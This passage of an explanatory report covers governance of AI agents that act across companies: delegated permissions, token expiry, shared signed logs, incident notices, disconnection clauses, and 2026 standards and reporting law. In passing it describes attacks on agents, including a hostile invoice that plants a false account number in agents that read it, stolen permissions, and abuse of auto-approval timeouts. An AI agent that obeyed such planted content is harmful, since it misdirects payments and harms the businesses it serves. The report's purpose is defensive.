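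NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, from an industry site, explains that common login standards let one program act for another but do not fully cover an agent that delegates to a second agent, which then calls a third. The firm could require every request to carry the whole chain of permissions and have the bank reject any request with a gap.

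Permissions can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer gives its agent a limit of $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000. The agent last checked its limit when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the deal would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

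Short expiry times limit the damage when a cancellation doesn't arrive. Suppose an agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and the bank checks nothing except the permission's expiry time. A thief who steals a new 24-hour permission could send up to $2.4 million before it expires, compared with $100,000 for a one-hour permission. However, the agent must keep renewing a short permission, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for agents that run for a long time.

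### Joining the records without exposing secrets

After an incident, investigators need to connect the firm's records to the payments company's. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign a record of its own agents' actions and that the companies share a tamper-evident log. Signing an entry stops a company from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

A full shared log would reveal prices, customers and bank details to business partners, some of whom may be competitors. To avoid this, each company can keep its own log and give the others only a hash of each entry. In a dispute, the company reveals the relevant entries and the others check them against the hashes.

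Hashes of short entries need extra protection. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a partner could hash them all on an ordinary computer and find the match. The company should attach a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only during an investigation.

Companies can also share warning signs without sharing their customers' data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns this way. This protects secrets better than a shared log does, but a pattern won't show investigators which agent changed a particular account number.

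### Incident notices

A notice should give other companies specific details to search for, such as the false account number, the time it first appeared, the hash of the hostile invoice and the names of the agents that read it. Partners could then check their own systems the same day.

Reporting a failure may embarrass a company or help someone sue it. Reid and colleagues say that public databases therefore contain mostly dramatic failures, while companies discover many subtler ones internally and never report them. They suggest that federated agreements make reporting compulsory. An agreement could encourage early reports by stating that a report is not an admission of fault.

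False notices are also a risk, because a competitor or an attacker could accuse a healthy agent to get it disconnected. Companies should sign their notices, and recipients should start with reversible steps, as with any other alarm.

### The right to disconnect

Companies need to agree on disconnection in advance because they may have to act before they know what caused an incident. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. The guidebook recommends having a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deploying it.

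The invoice firm's contract could let either side suspend the connection on reasonable suspicion, without proving fault. It should also cover what happens to payments already in progress, how staff will make urgent payments by hand, and who must agree before the companies reconnect. Without these terms, the firm might hesitate to disconnect for fear of breaking the contract, or disconnect in a hurry and leave many suppliers unpaid.

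The contract must also specify what happens when nobody responds to an approval request, and the default should be to block the payment. Nguyen and colleagues describe attackers who submit a risky request on a Friday to a system that approves it automatically after two hours without a response. Companies in different time zones are especially exposed to this attack.

A shared platform can suspend an agent for all its members, as a stock exchange halts trading, but no equivalent exists between platforms. Reid and colleagues say no standards body has brought the operators together to create one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents over a false alarm.

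### Standards and legal duties in late 2026

Most of the US standards work on agents is voluntary and unfinished. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines and research on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The proposal therefore leaves out the open environments where identity is hardest to establish.

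Guidance on tokens is further along. A token is a digital pass that lets software use a service without sending a password each time. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its advice on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers issuing, checking and revoking tokens, including across organisations that accept one another's logins. The advice is for federal agencies and cloud providers, but the invoice firm could ask its payments company to follow it.

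According to a NIST blog post, many of the identity problems with agents have affected older systems for decades, so companies needn't wait for new standards before fixing them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, cautions that the systems that agents rely on for identity and access are still maturing.

NIST is also adapting the US government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. The project's name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, follows a September 2026 executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, NIST listed networks of several agents only as a proposed use case for the project.

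Incident rules have a gap when no attacker is involved. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current US federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's *AI Incident Response* describes plans for separate guidance on attacks against AI and on AI misuse or malfunction. The misuse and malfunction guidance could fill the gap, but it focuses on national security and public safety, so it may not help with harms such as a misdirected payment.

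Legal duties to report also depend on the kind of harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for another company must tell that company about a data breach without undue delay. The payments company could have this duty if an incident exposed a sole trader's bank details, but not merely because its agent paid the wrong company. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but affected businesses may not hear about them.

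The law on losses is less settled. Reid and colleagues explain that liability normally depends on identifying a responsible person or company, but some failures arise from many agents' individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Until legislators or courts decide who pays in such cases, the invoice firm's best protection is a contract that assigns the losses, but it has no such contract with the strangers who email its receiving agent.
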